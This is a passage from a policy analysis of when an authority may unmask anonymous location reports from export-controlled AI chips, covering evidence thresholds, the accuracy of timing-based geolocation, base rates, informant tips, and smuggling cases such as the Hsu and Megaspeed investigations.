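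The other problem is that the formula allows suspicion based entirely on the group a chip belongs to. If a quarter of the chips reporting from a free-trade zone are diverted, every report from the zone has a 25% chance of coming from a violator, and a 20% threshold would let the authority unmask them all. Three-quarters of the operators would be innocent, and none of them could have avoided suspicion by behaving better. Geofence warrants, which require a company to disclose whose phones were near a crime, raise the same problem. The sensible solution is to require both a sufficient probability and at least one specific fact about the individual report, as the reasonable suspicion standard does.

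### One standard or several

A chip could be unmasked in stages. In the textbook design, each chip encrypts one identity under one key. A designer could instead have it encrypt the region it was licensed for, its first buyer and its serial number, each under a separate key. The zero-knowledge proof would show that all three match the chip's certificate. No known chip scheme does this, but the mathematics of group signatures doesn't seem to rule it out.

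The region label would supply much of the evidence in a diversion case. The authority already knows that the chip reported from near Hong Kong. If the label shows that Commerce licensed it for Hong Kong, the matter can end there without anyone learning whose chip it is. If the label shows Malaysia, the suspicion becomes far stronger. Only then would the authority ask who bought the chip, and it would need the serial number only to trace the chip through resellers or to recognise it in an inspection.

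Each stage has its own costs and benefits, and so its own threshold. The figures below are invented, but the order is plausible.

| What the authority learns | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed region | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| First buyer | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Exact chip | 2 | 3 | 40% |

A report with a 12% chance of a violation would justify revealing the region label and nothing more. No single standard can handle this report well, because one set at 40% would discard the lead and one set at 9% would expose many innocent companies, down to the serial numbers of their accelerators.

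Existing law also mostly sets stricter requirements for more revealing information. The U.S. Code requires a subpoena for a customer's name, a court order based on specific facts for most other records, and a warrant for the contents of recent messages. In *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that police could, without a prior court order, learn who held an internet address they already knew. For direct access to the stored traffic data, it required specific facts suggesting a serious crime. The French piracy scheme adds independent review when officials connect a repeat offender to the titles of his files.

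The main objection to stages is that an easy first stage makes the later ones easier. An investigator can open a thousand region labels on weak evidence and use whatever turns up to justify asking who the buyers are. The Canadian judges split on this question, and the majority assessed the first step by everything it can lead to. Applied strictly, that approach would give the region label the same threshold as the serial number and defeat the purpose of having stages. A compromise would be to set a low standard for the region label but also require the reviewer's approval, so that nobody could open labels in bulk without explaining why. Stages also give a smuggler time to move the chip, and they require guarding three keys, which is harder than guarding one.

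A region label also reveals the buyer if Commerce has licensed chips to only one company in that region, just as a location report does where there is only one operator. A staged rule would therefore need to set a minimum number of possible operators. If there are fewer, the authority should have to meet the evidence standard for revealing the buyer before it opens the region label.

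## Weighing an anomalous report

A threshold such as 20% is useful only if the reviewer can estimate the probability that a suspicious report comes from a diverted chip. The test's accuracy alone is not enough to determine that probability. Because honest chips far outnumber diverted ones, a location test that wrongly flags only one honest chip in a hundred can still produce nine false flags out of every ten.

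### Anomalies and their innocent causes

An authority can see that an anonymous report is odd without knowing who sent it. The table lists five anomalies that such a scheme could reveal, with explanations inferred from how the technology works.

| Anomaly | Possible violation | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reply too slow for the claimed region | Someone has moved the chip abroad | The signal took a congested or roundabout route |
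| Outdated firmware | The operator is avoiding an update that enforces a new rule | The operator postponed the update so as not to interrupt a long job |
| Failed rule check | The operator exceeded a limit, for example on the size of a training run | A meter is faulty, or the rule doesn't fit an unusual but lawful set-up |
| Reused token (a tag that should appear once per period appears twice) | Someone has copied the chip's private key | The connection dropped and the chip sent its report again |
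| More reports than registered chips | Someone is issuing false certificates | The manufacturer was late in registering new chips |

Old firmware is poor evidence of diversion, since a chip can run it while located where it is supposed to be. A failed rule check is more direct evidence, because the chip's hardware has signed a statement that the operator broke a limit. The authority would still want to know how many other chips failed the same check that week, because if thousands did, the most likely explanation is a problem with the rule.

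A reused token can be trivial or damning, depending on what else the two reports contain. Suppose a token appears on a report with a reply fast enough to place the chip near a server in Kuala Lumpur, and a minute later the same token appears on a report that places the chip near a server in Shanghai in the same way. No chip can travel the 3,700 kilometres between them in a minute, so two devices must be using one key.

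A surplus of reports is different because it concerns the whole group. If the register lists 100,000 chips and the tags show 100,300 signers, at least 300 signers are missing from the register. But any particular report has only about a 0.3% chance of being one of the extras, which is too low to justify opening it, so the authority should check the register first.

### What a reply time proves

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and a landmark server's signal has to reach the chip and return, so the chip's maximum distance in kilometres is

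*d* = 200 × (*t* − *c*) / 2,

where *t* is the total time in milliseconds and *c* is the time the chip takes to compute its answer. An authority that doesn't know *c* can set it to zero, which only makes the limit looser. A reply after 10 milliseconds then puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server, and a reply after 40 milliseconds puts it within 4,000.

For a server in Kuala Lumpur, a radius of 1,000 kilometres excludes all of mainland China. The 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out mainland China for a chip that should be in Malaysia, though the chip could still be in Singapore. A radius of 4,000 kilometres includes both Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur, so the 40-millisecond reply can't establish whether the chip is in China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*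 that a timed reply "can rule out that the chip is further away".

The one physical exception to this limit is a very direct chain of radio links. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light travels through fibre, so an operator with such a chain could answer within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 kilometres away. A cautious authority would use this larger figure near a border.

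Slow replies have many causes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal that draws on interviews with seven academics, warns that internet providers in less developed regions may send domestic traffic through another country and back. Some data centres use private networks that add delay, and ordinary firewalls block timing signals unless the operator changes the settings. The proposal recommends that each server time the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest result, which corrects for brief congestion but not for a permanent detour.

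A smuggler can also slow a reply on purpose to make a chip in Shanghai look like one in Malaysia with a bad connection, though he can't make the signal from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur travel faster than physics allows. Failure to confirm a location, the trigger in the later versions of the Chip Security Act, is therefore weak evidence of diversion.

Some supporters of location checks disagree. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an unusually large possible area is itself suspicious and that companies should have to report it to the authorities. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise treats a very broad area as a "red flag" for tampering. Tampering does produce this result, but whether it is good evidence of tampering depends on how many chips that haven't been tampered with also produce it. Neither argument can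 be settled without that number. The unsigned proposal suggests the more modest response of setting a maximum delay and retesting a chip when its reply takes longer.

### Measured accuracy

Engineers can locate a chip more precisely if they measure how fast signals actually travel between known places. In the method the unsigned proposal recommends, the landmark servers first measure the signal delays between one another, and engineers use the results to draw a curve showing the greatest distance that normally goes with each delay. Each server then measures the delay to the chip, and engineers use the curve to convert that delay into a distance and draw a circle of that radius around the server. The chip is probably where the circles overlap.

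The curve covers only about 95% of the measurements, so in roughly one case in 20 the true distance is greater than the curve allows, and the circle excludes the chip's true location. With five servers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one circle is too small is 23%. This is one reason to use a method that tolerates some bad measurements. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes one that is meant to work even when a large fraction of the participants misbehave.

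Cheats can also exploit the calibration. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that an operator could shorten the reply time by using "dark fibre", meaning spare cable outside the public internet. The cable runs straighter than the usual route, so the curve underestimates the chip's distance from the server. An attacker who controls a landmark server could falsify the timings. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that attackers who both add and remove delay can forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of the place they choose. Some of those attacks tampered with ordinary pings, which carry no signature. Such tampering is harder when the chip must sign a fresh random number, because it can't answer before the number arrives.

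The best-known accuracy figures come from tests on ordinary computers. According to the unsigned proposal, Kohls and Diaz's *VerLoc* achieved a median error of less than 100 kilometres in a European test that used 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues did about as well in the United States with 450. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Seoul from North Korea, which is about 50 kilometres away, and half of the errors are larger than the median. The proposal therefore calls for more servers near such borders, and possibly for authenticated satellite signals.

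Advocates sometimes promise a more precise location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometres) but cites no trial. As a strict limit, 80 kilometres would require a complete reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it, so almost every data centre would need a server nearby.

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five kinds of location check. The report requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and finds that only physical inspections and timed signals meet all four conditions. It also simulates more than 10 million scenarios, in which inspections never find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob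 Feldgoise, one of the report's authors, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

That result strongly favours timing, but it measures only how many diverted chips a method finds for the money. A method can do best on that measure and still flag a great many chips that were never diverted. Feldgoise describes flags as leads for investigators, recommends following up with inspections, and says that timed signals have serious limitations. Calling a flag a lead makes sense when the chip's owner is known, since the next step may be a telephone call, but the next step after an anonymous report is to unmask the chip.

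Engineers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, but a demonstration on a few chips can't establish a low error rate. Even if 300 chips that were where their owners said they were all passed, the authority could be 95% confident only that the rate of false flags was below about 1%. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could supply a larger sample, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates a chip's position partly from network delay. If independent inspectors confirmed the locations of a few thousand of the chips it covers, a reviewer could estimate the error rate from the results.

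Looking up a chip's internet address is easier than timing its replies, but generally less accurate. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at Chinese addresses, using publicly accessible monitoring pages. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that traffic could be passing through China while the hardware was elsewhere, and that the firm had not established any violation. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* is less careful and treats the chips as being in China. Lava had the chips' identifiers but couldn't be sure of their location, the reverse of the problem with an anonymous report.

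### A million chips, a thousand of them diverted

The *base rate* is the share of reporting chips that are in fact diverted or breaking a rule. It matters as much as the test's accuracy.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000,000 chips send anonymous reports and 1,000 of them are diverted, a base rate of 0.1%. A timing test flags 95% of the diverted chips and 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 950 diverted chips and, out of 999,000 honest ones, 9,990. The chance that a flagged chip is diverted is

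950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%.

Now suppose that 10,000 of the million chips are diverted and the test is exactly the same.

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Diverted chips flagged | 950 | 9,500 |
| Honest chips flagged | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged chip is diverted | 8.7% | 49% |

The flag falls well short of a 20% threshold at the lower base rate, but at the higher one it exceeds what most American judges seem to mean by probable cause. A requester who tells the reviewer only that the test is "95% accurate" has left out the base rate, which determines whether the flag meets the threshold.

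The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a chip is diverted start at 1 to 999. A diverted chip is 95 times as likely to raise a flag as an honest chip (95% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 95, giving 95 to 999. A flag would have to multiply the starting odds by about 250 to raise the probability of diversion to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A test that flags 95% of diverted chips could do that only if it flagged fewer than one honest chip in about 260.

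By the same arithmetic, a very broad possible area does not by itself make diversion likely. Suppose one honest chip in ten has a connection bad enough to produce such an area. Even if 95% of diverted chips produce one too, a chip with a broad area has less than a 1% chance of having been diverted.

A passed test, however, is strong evidence that a chip has not been diverted. In the original example, 50 diverted chips pass along with 989,010 that were not diverted, so a chip that passes has about one chance in 20,000 of being diverted. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that location checks would let officials set aside chips that are "very likely to not have been smuggled" and concentrate on the rest.

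Nobody knows the real base rate. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had found diversion of less than 0.5%, and that tens of millions of its processors were in service in approved countries. At a base rate of 0.5%, a flag in the example would mean a 32% chance of diversion. But court cases include only detected smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, that is equivalent to 1.5% of Nvidia's total, although the total may include many processors that smugglers wouldn't want.

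Neither figure is quite the one a reviewer needs, because chips that smugglers keep off the network don't appear in the reports. The base rate of diversion among *reporting* chips is therefore probably lower than the rate among all chips, perhaps much lower. The reviewer should ask for a range of estimates and check whether the request would succeed at the low end.

Chips also go silent for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, about 4,500 of the million chips would fail each year, more than four times the number diverted in the original example.

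### Checking with another server

The authority can improve its evidence by having a different landmark server send a fresh challenge to every flagged chip. Suppose that 80% of the diverted chips still flagged fail this check, as do 5% of the honest ones. About 760 diverted and 500 honest chips remain, and the chance that any one of them is diverted rises from 8.7% to

760 / (760 + 500) = 60%.

One extra check raised the evidence from less than half the 20% threshold to three times it without revealing a name, but 190 diverted chips went undetected. When a check has so little downside, a reviewer should normally refuse a request that rests on one server's reading.

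The improvement depends on where the 5% comes from. If engineers measured it on ordinary honest chips, it may be far too low for honest chips that have already failed once. Multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that an honest chip that fails with one server is no more likely to fail with another. But both signals pass through the data centre's own connection, and perhaps through the same undersea cable. If a shared link is slow or broken, the replies to both servers will be slow.

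Suppose such shared faults cause a tenth of the 9,990 false flags, and every one of those chips fails again. Then 999 honest chips remain flagged because of shared faults and about 450 others by chance, and the 60% figure falls to 34%. If shared faults cause half of the false flags, it falls to 13%, barely better than the single test. A third or fourth server on the same route would add almost nothing. The engineers should choose servers that reach the data centre through different providers and, before sending any request to the reviewer, check whether other chips in the area slowed at the same time.

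### What unlinkable reports hide

Measuring over time would help to distinguish faults from smuggling, since many network faults last only hours. The unsigned proposal recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. The authority can do this only if it knows which readings belong to the same chip, and unlinkable reports hide that information.

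In the million-chip example, suppose every chip reports once a month and honest chips fail at random 1% of the time. Over a year, about 113,500 honest chips would fail at least once. If the authority can link the reports, it can wait until a chip has failed three times. Only about 200 honest chips would fail that often, along with practically all of the 1,000 diverted ones, so a chip with three failures would have an 83% chance of being diverted. If the reports are unlinkable, the chance that a failed report came from a diverted chip stays at 8.7%.

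Shared faults would also weaken the 83%, because a chip on a permanently bad route fails every month. Even so, the comparison shows that the better a scheme hides the operator, the weaker the grounds for suspecting any particular one. A tag that stayed the same for a year would let the authority count failures, but also follow each chip's movements all that time. A tag that lasted a week would allow several readings and reveal much less.

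The check by another server has a similar problem. If the connection closes between the two challenges, the operator can have a different chip answer the second one, and the authority won't notice. So the second server has to send its challenge during the same session, or the two replies have to carry the same tag.

Anonymity also rules out most of the usual follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timing as a first check and video or on-site inspections when an anomaly appears, but inspectors need an address. The unsigned proposal involves asking internet providers and chip users about unusual routes, which would identify the operator as surely as the opening key. An authority that keeps its promise of anonymity must therefore decide whether to ask for a name at a stage when an ordinary investigator would still be gathering evidence.

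### Forged reports

All these calculations assume that the chip named in a signature is the chip that signed. Researchers have extracted signing keys from supposedly secure hardware, so a valid signature can name the wrong chip.

Suppose, in the example, that 200 forged reports join the 760 from diverted chips and the 500 from honest ones that failed both checks. The chance that someone has broken a rule rises from 60% to 66%, but the chance that unmasking leads to a diverted chip falls from 60% to 52%. In 14% of cases, unmasking leads to the owner of a copied key, who may know nothing about the forgery. A request should therefore estimate separately how likely a violation is and how likely it is that the name in the report belongs to the violator. If the same tag has appeared in two distant places, a violation is close to certain, but the chance that the report names the violator may be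 low.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by keys. A program makes parts of the chip race one another to update a counter, and the order in which they finish is characteristic of that chip. In a trial on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, it identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from the better of two. Tee and Happel say the method needs testing on many more chips, at different temperatures and after transport, before anyone could rely on it.

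The program also takes about 2.9 seconds to run, which is a problem for measuring distance. An operator who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. A fingerprint also identifies the chip, so it can't form part of an anonymous report. An authority could still use one after unmasking, to test whether the device responding under a chip's identity is the one the manufacturer registered.

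## Weighing seized chips and tips

Customs officers who find an AI chip in a crate can identify it without an opening key, because the manufacturer can use its serial number to look up who bought it. They may still want to know where the chip ran before they found it, and whether it sent any of the anonymous reports in the authority's files. An informant, by contrast, may name a company but have no hardware to show.

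### Matching a seized chip to its past reports

The serial number printed on a machine is easy to fake. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* repeats a claim, from a person close to the server maker Supermicro, that some customers copied serial numbers onto other servers, and adds that some smugglers changed the numbers in the operating system. It is safer to switch the chip on and have it sign a fresh random number, because a new sticker does not affect the signature. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that modern AI chips can prove their identity this way.

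Whether investigators can then find the chip's old reports depends on the signature scheme. In the textbook design, the chip encrypts its identity with new randomness each time, so even someone holding the chip can't recognise the reports it signed. But the holders of the opening key can answer the narrower question of whether a given report came from this chip.

The test can use ElGamal encryption, a common choice. The opening key is *s*, *g* is a public number, and *h* = *g*ˢ. A chip with identity *I* picks a random *r* and puts the pair (*g*ʳ, *I* × *h*ʳ) in its report. To test for the seized chip, whose identity is *J*, the key holders divide the second number by *J*, raise both numbers to a secret random power *z*, and decrypt. The result is (*I*/*J*)ᶻ. If the seized chip sent the report, *I* equals *J* and the result is 1. Otherwise the result is a random-looking number that reveals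 nothing about *I*. If several holders share the key and each contributes part of *z*, they learn only whether the seized chip sent the report. Markus Jakobsson and Ari Juels described this kind of comparison in 2000.

A second design needs no opening key. Each report carries a random number *b* and the value *b*ˣ, where *x* is the chip's secret, along with a proof that the chip used the right *x*. Investigators give the seized chip the *b* from an old report and check whether it returns the same *b*ˣ. Direct anonymous attestation uses this technique to recognise reports signed with stolen keys. But a thief or second-hand buyer could run the same test unless the firmware requires the authority's permission.

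Suppose customs officers in Singapore seize a used server on its way to Hong Kong. The authority finds five months of matching reports, all from near the first buyer's data centre in Malaysia, the last dated 3 April. The buyer probably ran the server until then and should be able to explain where it went. If there are no matches, the server may have run without a network connection, or it may never have gone into service, which would cast suspicion on the reseller or the freight company. A match can also mislead if someone has copied the chip's key.

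The test protects other operators only while the list of candidates is short. Anyone who compares one report with all million chips in the register has unmasked it. The reviewer should therefore limit the comparison to chips that investigators hold, or whose serial numbers they have from other evidence.

### The $160 million case

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

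The Wire China reports that Commerce agents detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta that February, and that he then switched to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors have charged two other men in connection with the network, but the claims against them are allegations.

Some of the most useful evidence came from a logistics firm. O'Neill (2025), a Commerce agent, states under oath in *Criminal Complaint* that the firm's representative told agents on 10 May 2025 about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 on their way. The firm's orders typically gave the pallets' number, weight and size but not their contents. The representative had seen the Nvidia name on the goods and had taken photographs. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently a fake company. Export papers allegedly described the chips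 as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". O'Neill accuses Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, of directing the workers. One of them said he had relabelled goods for Gong four or five times.

Agents then moved the chips to a government warehouse. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a statement by another Commerce agent, alleges that the intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. One of the conspirators allegedly offered $1 million for their release, provided that inspectors could see them first. Benlin Yuan, who runs a Virginia IT company, allegedly helped to supply the inspectors and later worked on a false story to persuade Commerce to return the chips. One of his employees became a cooperating witness.

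Unmasking would have added nothing at the warehouse, because boxed chips are unpowered and send no reports, and agents could identify the seized chips directly. It could have helped earlier, because some of the smuggled chips reached China. If one of the first had reported from there, unmasking it would have led agents through the seller's records to Houston, perhaps months before the logistics firm talked. But a buyer who had paid smugglers for a chip would have had a strong reason to keep it offline.

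### The server case of March 2026

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and two other men with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and that a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

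The defendants allegedly displayed thousands of nonworking dummy servers to pass the manufacturer's audits. Before a Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies. The Justice Department did not say in its press release what first led investigators to the scheme.

An inspector could have exposed the dummies without anonymous reports by switching on a random sample of servers and having each one sign a number. If half the servers were dummies, the chance that a sample of 20 would all be real is about one in a million. If one in ten were dummies, the chance is 12%, so the sample would need to be larger. The inspector would also have to time the responses, because a dummy with a network card could forward the number to the real server in China.

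Unmasking might have helped more here than in the Houston case. The buyer told auditors that the servers were in its warehouses. If some of those servers had reported from China, unmasking even one would have linked it to the buyer's purchase orders and contradicted that claim.

### What one chip proves about the others

How strongly a diverted chip counts as evidence against everything sold with it depends on how investigators found it. An unlicensed restricted chip found in China is diverted by definition, so investigators can't use 30 such finds to estimate what share of the chips they didn't find were diverted.

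Suppose all 30 came from one customer's order of 500, and the reseller that supplied it had sold 20,000 chips to 40 customers. The seizure proves that at least 6% of the customer's chips were diverted, but only 0.15% of the reseller's. The true shares could be much higher. The customer may have sold its entire order to smugglers, or a thief may have taken four servers from its loading bay. To find out, inspectors could ask to see ten of the remaining 470 chips, chosen at random. If all ten were missing, the inspectors could be 95% confident that at least about three-quarters of the 470 were missing.

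The New Jersey pallets allegedly passed through the same relabelling operation, which gives good reason to suspect every chip on them. In the server case, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specify equals about a fifth of the $2.5 billion that the Southeast Asian company spent. If the allegation is true and those servers were among the company's purchases, a server picked at random from those purchases has at least a 20% chance of having been diverted, which just reaches the threshold in the earlier example with *B* = 4 and *C* = 1. The manufacturer's other customers have no such connection with the scheme, even though a co-founder of the manufacturer is among the accused.

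The inference is weakest when it extends to a whole region. Days after the indictment, senators asked Commerce to consider pausing licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Congress and Commerce may reasonably base trade policy on a pattern, but a request to unmask a particular Malaysian chip needs more evidence, because most companies in Malaysia have nothing to do with these defendants.

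Trade records are another way to test the inference. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Such records can show whether a buyer's other orders followed the same route, without anyone opening a report.

### Checking a tip

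A chip authority could borrow from two well-known American court cases on anonymous tips. In *Illinois v. Gates*, an anonymous letter writer told police that a married couple dealt in drugs, and predicted that the wife would drive their car to Florida and leave it to be loaded, and that the husband would fly down and drive it back. Police watched the husband fly to Florida, stay in a room registered in his wife's name and set off north by car the next morning. The Supreme Court held that the letter and these observations were enough for a search warrant. It told judges to weigh all the circumstances together, including the informant's truthfulness and source of knowledge, rather than treat these two as separate requirements.

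In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found him, searched him and found the gun. The US Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful because a tip has to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality". Anyone who had walked past the bus stop could have described the shirt, so confirming the description did not show that the caller knew about the gun.

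Suppose an anonymous email names a data centre in Hong Kong and claims that it runs 2,000 restricted chips licensed for use in Malaysia. The authority confirms that the building exists, belongs to the company named and has enough electricity for 2,000 chips. Under the reasoning in *J.L.*, these details do not corroborate the allegation about the chips, because many people know them and they are equally true of a lawful data centre.

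The email is much stronger evidence if it also predicts that the servers will be off between midnight and 4 a.m. on Saturday, and the number of chips reporting from around Hong Kong falls by about 2,000 during those hours. The authority can see the drop by counting tags, without unmasking anyone, if the chips report often enough. Few outsiders would know about the shutdown in advance, so a correct prediction shows that the informant has inside knowledge of the site. It doesn't show that the chips are unlicensed, so the authority should still check the licence files. If the informant also supplies serial numbers, the key holders can run the matching test on only those chips.

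Even a weak tip can matter when there is other evidence. In the million-chip example, a chip that failed one timing test had an 8.7% chance of having been diverted, or odds of 95 to 999. Suppose informants are three times as likely to send this kind of tip about a diverted chip as about a lawful one. The tip then raises the odds to 285 to 999, or 22%, just over a 20% threshold. This works only if the tip is independent of the failed test, because a tip sent by someone who had heard about the failure adds nothing. The factor of three is invented, and an authority could estimate a real one only by recording how its earlier tips turned out.

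### Insiders, suppliers and rivals

A named insider's tip is usually stronger evidence than an anonymous caller's, because investigators can ask how he knows and punish him if he lies. The New Jersey informant, for example, described goods he had seen himself, and agents confirmed the hidden part of his story, the relabelling, by seeing it themselves.

Insiders have motives too. Fox discloses that the cooperating employee was seeking permanent residency in the United States, had no criminal record and was not helping in return for money or leniency. O'Neill discloses that the worker who described the relabelling had been arrested by agents for entering the country improperly, which gave him a reason to please them. A request to unmask a chip should give the reviewer the same kind of information.

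In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court narrowly accepted an anonymous emergency call about a dangerous driver, partly because the emergency system can trace callers. An authority could similarly take a middle course between named witnesses and unknown callers by letting informants give their names to the reviewer alone.

Suppliers can act before a chip ships. In another case that prosecutors brought in March 2026, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. The Justice Department alleges that they named Thai companies as the buyers when the servers were bound for China. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off the authorities, and Nvidia stated that the buyers received none of its chips. Unmasking could not have been used in this case, because the buyers had no chip that could send a report.

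Suppliers also have a legal reason to report suspicions. In a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites Commerce guidance that a company that goes ahead despite unexplained warning signs may be treated as having known about the violation. This encourages suppliers to report real smuggling, but also to report doubtful customers just to protect themselves.

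The same letter cites a claim by Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its 2026 financial year, partly through smuggling. Culper is a short-seller, which bets on share prices falling, so it profits if investors believe the claim. The claim may still be true, but given this incentive the reviewer should look at the underlying documents and give the accusation itself little weight.

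Rewards bring out information that people would otherwise be afraid to give. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. On a $100 million fine, that is $10 million to $30 million, enough to compensate an engineer who may never work in the industry again. Informants gain nothing by lying, because the money depends on a successful case. But guessing carries no penalty, so an informant may report every data centre he can think of. Requiring a signed statement would deter some of this, since knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. The reward should never depend on whether the authority unmasks a chip.

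A competitor may send in a tip without being offered a reward. If unmasking exposes a rival's purchase orders, it harms the rival even when the accusation is false. A competitor could also buy a second-hand server that once belonged to the rival, run it in Hong Kong and report it anonymously. The chip would be genuine and in the wrong place, and its sales records would lead to the rival. Investigators should therefore ask the first buyer for resale records before accusing it. They should also tell the informant nothing about whose chip it was, or competitors could use tips to find out where their rivals' hardware is.

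### Judging secret intelligence

Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn things that a landmark server can't, for example by intercepting a smuggler's messages. The reviewer can't judge this information without knowing where it came from, but revealing the source may end the interception or get somebody killed. So the agency will prefer to give only its conclusion and ask the reviewer to trust it.

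Intelligence services can use the NATO system to grade a tip's source from A to F for reliability and its information from 1 to 6 for credibility. A grade of B2 means that a usually reliable source has supplied information that is probably true. Information gets a 1 only if other, independent sources confirm it. A reviewer could ask for both grades, but the agency that assigns them also wants its unmasking request approved.

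Repetition can make one source look like many. Before the Iraq war, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who claimed to know about mobile biological weapons laboratories. His claims turned out to be fabricated. A reviewer should ask how many people originally supplied the information.

The United States already has judges who review secret evidence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps based on classified applications, usually after hearing only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap a former campaign adviser. The applications left out several facts that weakened the case. The judges had the necessary clearances, but they could assess only what the FBI gave them.

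A reviewer for chip requests would therefore need, besides a clearance, the power to read the original intelligence report and question the officer responsible for it, even if he never learns the source's name. The agency should have to tell him about earlier mistakes by the same source and about colleagues who disagree. How much of this the operator may see is a separate problem.

A sensible rule would also require at least one piece of evidence that the reviewer can check himself. The authority might use intelligence to choose a building, then use a second landmark server to test the chips reporting from there. The agency must still disclose that intelligence prompted the test, since the reviewer needs to know whether officials tested only one building or tested a hundred until one failed. The drawback is that some chips will stay masked despite accurate intelligence about them, because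 there is no supporting evidence that an outsider can check.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. American officials have been investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Most of the dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, as summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

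| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| October 2025 | The New York Times reports on the inquiry; Senator Cotton asks Commerce to investigate |
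| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
| 17 November 2026 | The departments describe the investigation but announce no charges |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List |

Companies on the Entity List need a licence to obtain American exports, and Commerce is likely to refuse it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts demanding an explanation for the delay. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with export controls, and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

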